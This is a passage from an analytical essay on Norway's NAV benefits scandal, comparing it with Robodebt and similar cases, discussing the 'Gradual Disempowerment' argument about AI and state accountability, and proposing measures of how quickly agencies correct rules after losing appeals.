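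That ruling would not have cleared him completely, because it rested on the 2012 rules, which covered only the last five months of the period in his indictment. But it was a good reason to review every conviction for travelling within the EEA. The Supreme Court heard his case again in 2021 and found that the Norwegian requirement had been unlawful for the earlier period too.

### Why the rulings did not travel

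*Blindsonen* ("The Blind Spot", Norges offentlige utredninger, 2020), the report of a government inquiry, found that NAV had overturned individual decisions when people challenged its interpretation, but had not changed its circulars, the written instructions its staff follow. The directorate had assumed that the internal appeals unit or the tribunal would correct a circular if it was wrong, but nobody was using the results of appeals to check the circulars.

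The tribunal shares the blame. After June 2017, some of its members kept deciding similar cases without mentioning the EEA rules. Its head could have assigned a larger panel to settle the point, but did not. The inquiry thought the tribunal saw itself too much as a court that communicates only through its rulings. It recommended that the tribunal have a way to respond when NAV fails to follow an important ruling. Since December 2020, anyone has been able to read the tribunal's fully reasoned rulings for free, according to Trygderetten's *Årsrapport 2020*.

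The political scientists Pavone and Stiansen (2022) argue in *The Shadow Effect of Courts* that officials eventually changed course to keep the question away from the EFTA Court, whose influence the government wanted to limit. The timing fits their argument, because the directorate went to the ministry only after the tribunal had threatened a referral, some 17 months after its first ruling. But NAV's appeals unit had written to the directorate a year before the threat, and staff had been discussing the problem since then. The threat probably explains why the matter suddenly became urgent, but it does not prove that every official involved had the same motive. The question reached the EFTA Court anyway, when the Supreme Court asked for its opinion in A's case.

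Some of the information had reached the government long before. In 2010 the tribunal had overturned a refusal of unemployment benefit to someone living in another EEA country. NAV's director wrote to ask the ministry whether changing that practice would have "ripple effects" on other benefits, including the allowance A was receiving. The practice for those benefits stayed the same for another nine years. Eriksen and Ikdahl count this among several missed opportunities. They think the authorities would have found the error sooner if they had followed up the wider effects of rulings, kept fewer of their legal opinions secret and worried less about their chances of losing in court.

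It is harder to say what parliament knew. A 2014 study concluded that Norway could not enforce the stay requirement within the EEA, and that the only way to limit payments was to make stricter demands on what recipients did to get back to work. Finn Arnesen, who led the inquiry, said that a government white paper had followed up the study, so the issue had been before parliament. According to a parliamentary question published by Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, the white paper left out the study's conclusion. If so, members who read a general account of benefits abroad could hardly have worked out that the agency was enforcing an unlawful rule.

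Ministers also learned of the problem in stages. According to the inquiry's chronology, the question reached the ministry's political leadership before the ministry approved the change of practice, but the ministry discovered the scale of the error only later in 2019. A committee report from Stortinget (2020) records that on 5 November, eight days after the public disclosure, Hauglie told parliament that the rules had not been accessible enough. That was true, but NAV had received the tribunal's interpretation of them more than two years earlier.

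### How much of the problem was automation

Most of what went wrong in Norway could have happened without software. People wrote the mistaken circulars, other people applied them, and managers left them in place after losing appeals.

Having people in the process also helped less than the argument about officials would predict. A few of NAV's staff asked about the interpretation through informal channels and got no answer. The inquiry received no documents showing that any employee had warned that NAV was applying the rules incorrectly. Staff worked from the circulars so that they did not have to interpret the law themselves, which made them little more of a check on NAV's interpretation than a program would have been. The people who did pass the problem upward worked in the tribunal and the internal appeals unit, and an agency could keep both after automating its front-line decisions.

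But this error was unusually hard for a clerk to see, because finding it required knowing that a European regulation overrode a Norwegian statute. Lawyers, prosecutors and Supreme Court judges had all missed it. Robodebt's error was much easier to recognise, since anyone looking at a casual worker's payslips could tell that she had not earned the same amount every fortnight. An agency that removes staff is likely to lose more information about errors like Robodebt's than about errors in applying European law.

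Technology did make the Norwegian error more harmful. NAV acquired tools that could trace IP addresses, which show roughly where someone is connecting to the internet, and so made unreported trips easier to detect. In a number of cases, NAV stopped or reclaimed a benefit only because the person had stayed elsewhere in the EEA, and nobody considered whether the trip had interfered with their treatment or return to work. A's lawyers also argued that NAV had processed his forms electronically and that the forms had not asked about travel. If they were right, he had no obvious place to mention his trips, and no official read the forms who might have asked about them.

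### What the gradual disempowerment argument adds

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken people's hold over the state. They think governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because the state needs people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey the law voluntarily. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth and did most of its administration, its government would have less reason to make concessions to the public.

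Officials apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. AI systems that remained under control would not "challenge authority based on personal convictions", and the paper suggests that some governments would find this attractive. Elections and oversight boards might survive but have little real control over the systems carrying out policy.

The paper's chapter on states discusses law in terms of AI systems that draft legislation, interpret it or judge cases, and a legal system that becomes too complicated for people to use. It does not discuss appeals against benefit decisions, so applying its argument to them goes beyond what the chapter says. If fewer officials can object to a harmful rule, appeals become a more important source of information about it. But the same argument implies that information may not be enough, because a government that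 no longer needed its citizens could read every ruling, understand exactly whom it was harming and still keep the rule.

The scandals in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Norway are poor evidence for this theory. All of those governments still depended on their citizens' taxes, work and votes when they ignored or overlooked the harm. They used fairly simple software, or none, and people chose what to do about the appeals. At most, the scandals suggest the existing channels were unreliable before AI put any pressure on them.

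Critics also question the theory itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The more modest worry about appeals does not depend on that assumption, because an agency can already replace a clerk with a coded formula.

### Objections and replies

Few people appeal, and those who do are unrepresentative, so a legislator who judged an agency by its appeals could get the wrong idea of how often it errs. That matters less if appeals serve only to prompt investigations. A single ruling can justify one, and the investigators can then find out how many people the rule has affected.

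A worse problem appeared in Norway. People do not appeal on the right ground if they do not know that the law is on their side. NAV's claimants believed they had broken a valid rule, and very few of their lawyers knew otherwise. One lawyer who raised EEA law in a criminal case was told that the accused had to obey "Norwegian rules". Legislators therefore also need checks that do not depend on appeals, such as an auditor who reviews a random sample of decisions. The auditor would have to compare the decisions with the law itself, because NAV's decisions would have looked correct under its own circulars.

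Another objection is that the tribunal is unelected, so its view should not count against that of a minister who answers to parliament. In Norway, however, the tribunal was applying rules that had been part of Norwegian law since June 2012, so it was NAV that had departed from what the country's elected authorities had agreed to. The objection has more force when a statute is unclear and the tribunal may have misread it, as the Australian tribunal did in Chaplin's case. Norges offentlige utredninger recommends a sensible rule for both situations, which is that NAV must either change its practice for everyone or contest the ruling in the courts, which can overturn it.

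A government that persists after losing appeals may also be giving voters what they want. According to the Norwegian inquiry, successive governments concentrated on efficient administration, fighting fraud and paying fewer benefits abroad. Following recipients closely to get them back to work also had broad political support, so NAV's strictness may well have been popular.

But voters who supported firm action against fraud did not necessarily support prison for people who took lawful trips, and they could not have approved of something they did not know was happening. Secrecy also worked against voters who wanted strict rules. The 2014 study had identified a lawful way to be strict, and parliament could have debated tougher activity requirements if the government had told it plainly that the stay requirement was unenforceable. This reply is weaker in the Dutch case, because the lower house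 was itself pressing for strictness in 2014, and more information from appeals might not have changed its members' minds.

Legislators can also respond to a ruling by changing the law to reverse it. This can be more democratic than quiet compliance, because members have to vote in public and their opponents can campaign on the result. Such a law is easier to defend when it applies only to future decisions. Australia's 2025 law on income apportionment also validated old calculations while a claimant was still in court, so it took away arguments that people already had. Regulations are a weaker form of consent than a statute because ministers write them. The British government used regulations when it tried to undo the tribunal's ruling on psychological distress.

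Norway's parliament had less freedom because it could not have restored the stay requirement for trips within the EEA without breaking an international agreement or persuading the other members to amend it. Voters could still have held a government responsible for accepting or challenging those limits, but only if they knew about them.

### Measuring how an agency responds

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence what governments do, but do not say how to measure it. Appeals offer a place to start, and the simplest measure is the time from the first ruling against an agency to a change in the general rule.

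| Case | Ruling | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's fraud findings | *Proulx*, October 2014 | Automatic findings stop, August 2015 | 10 months |
| British disability benefit | MH, November 2016 | New guidance, June 2018 | 19 months |
| Norway's stay requirement | First tribunal ruling on sickness benefits, June 2017 | Notices to staff, spring 2019 | Almost 2 years |
| Robodebt | Carney's ruling, March 2017 | Debts based only on averaging stop, November 2019 | 32 months |

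These times are not directly comparable. The Michigan and Robodebt rulings are the best documented of their kind but probably not the first, so the true delays there may be longer. The MH ruling was binding, while the others carried less authority. It is also unclear whether the Michigan ruling contributed to the change at all.

An agency could game this measure by settling every appeal it expected to lose, since it would then never receive an adverse ruling. The clock should therefore start when the agency first concedes a case on the disputed point. The clock should stop if the agency takes the ruling to a higher court and pauses similar cases. Otherwise, the measure would penalise an agency for openly contesting a mistaken ruling. A second clock could run until the legislature hears about the problem, which took about 28 months in Norway.

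The share of affected people whose cases the agency has corrected is more important and harder to calculate. Suppose an agency has made 200,000 decisions under a rule that a court later rejects. It invites people to write in, 2,000 do, and it repays 1,800 of them. The agency can report that it repaid 90 per cent of applicants. But if a random sample of 1,000 decisions contains 60 that were wrong, the rule harmed about 12,000 people, and the agency has repaid only about 15 per cent of them. Given the sample size, the true share could reasonably be from 12 to 20 per cent.

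Agencies should also report how much of each person's loss they have repaired. In November 2019, NAV told A that it had reversed its decision for the period after 1 June 2012 but might still have to consider the earlier period. A count of corrected cases could have included him at that point, even though most of his trips to Italy fell in the earlier period, which NAV had not yet dealt with.

None of these figures would include the harm to people who believed the rule and stayed at home when they could lawfully have visited their families. The 7,510 people in NAV's count had received a wrongful decision, but those who stayed at home had no decision to appeal and no money to reclaim.
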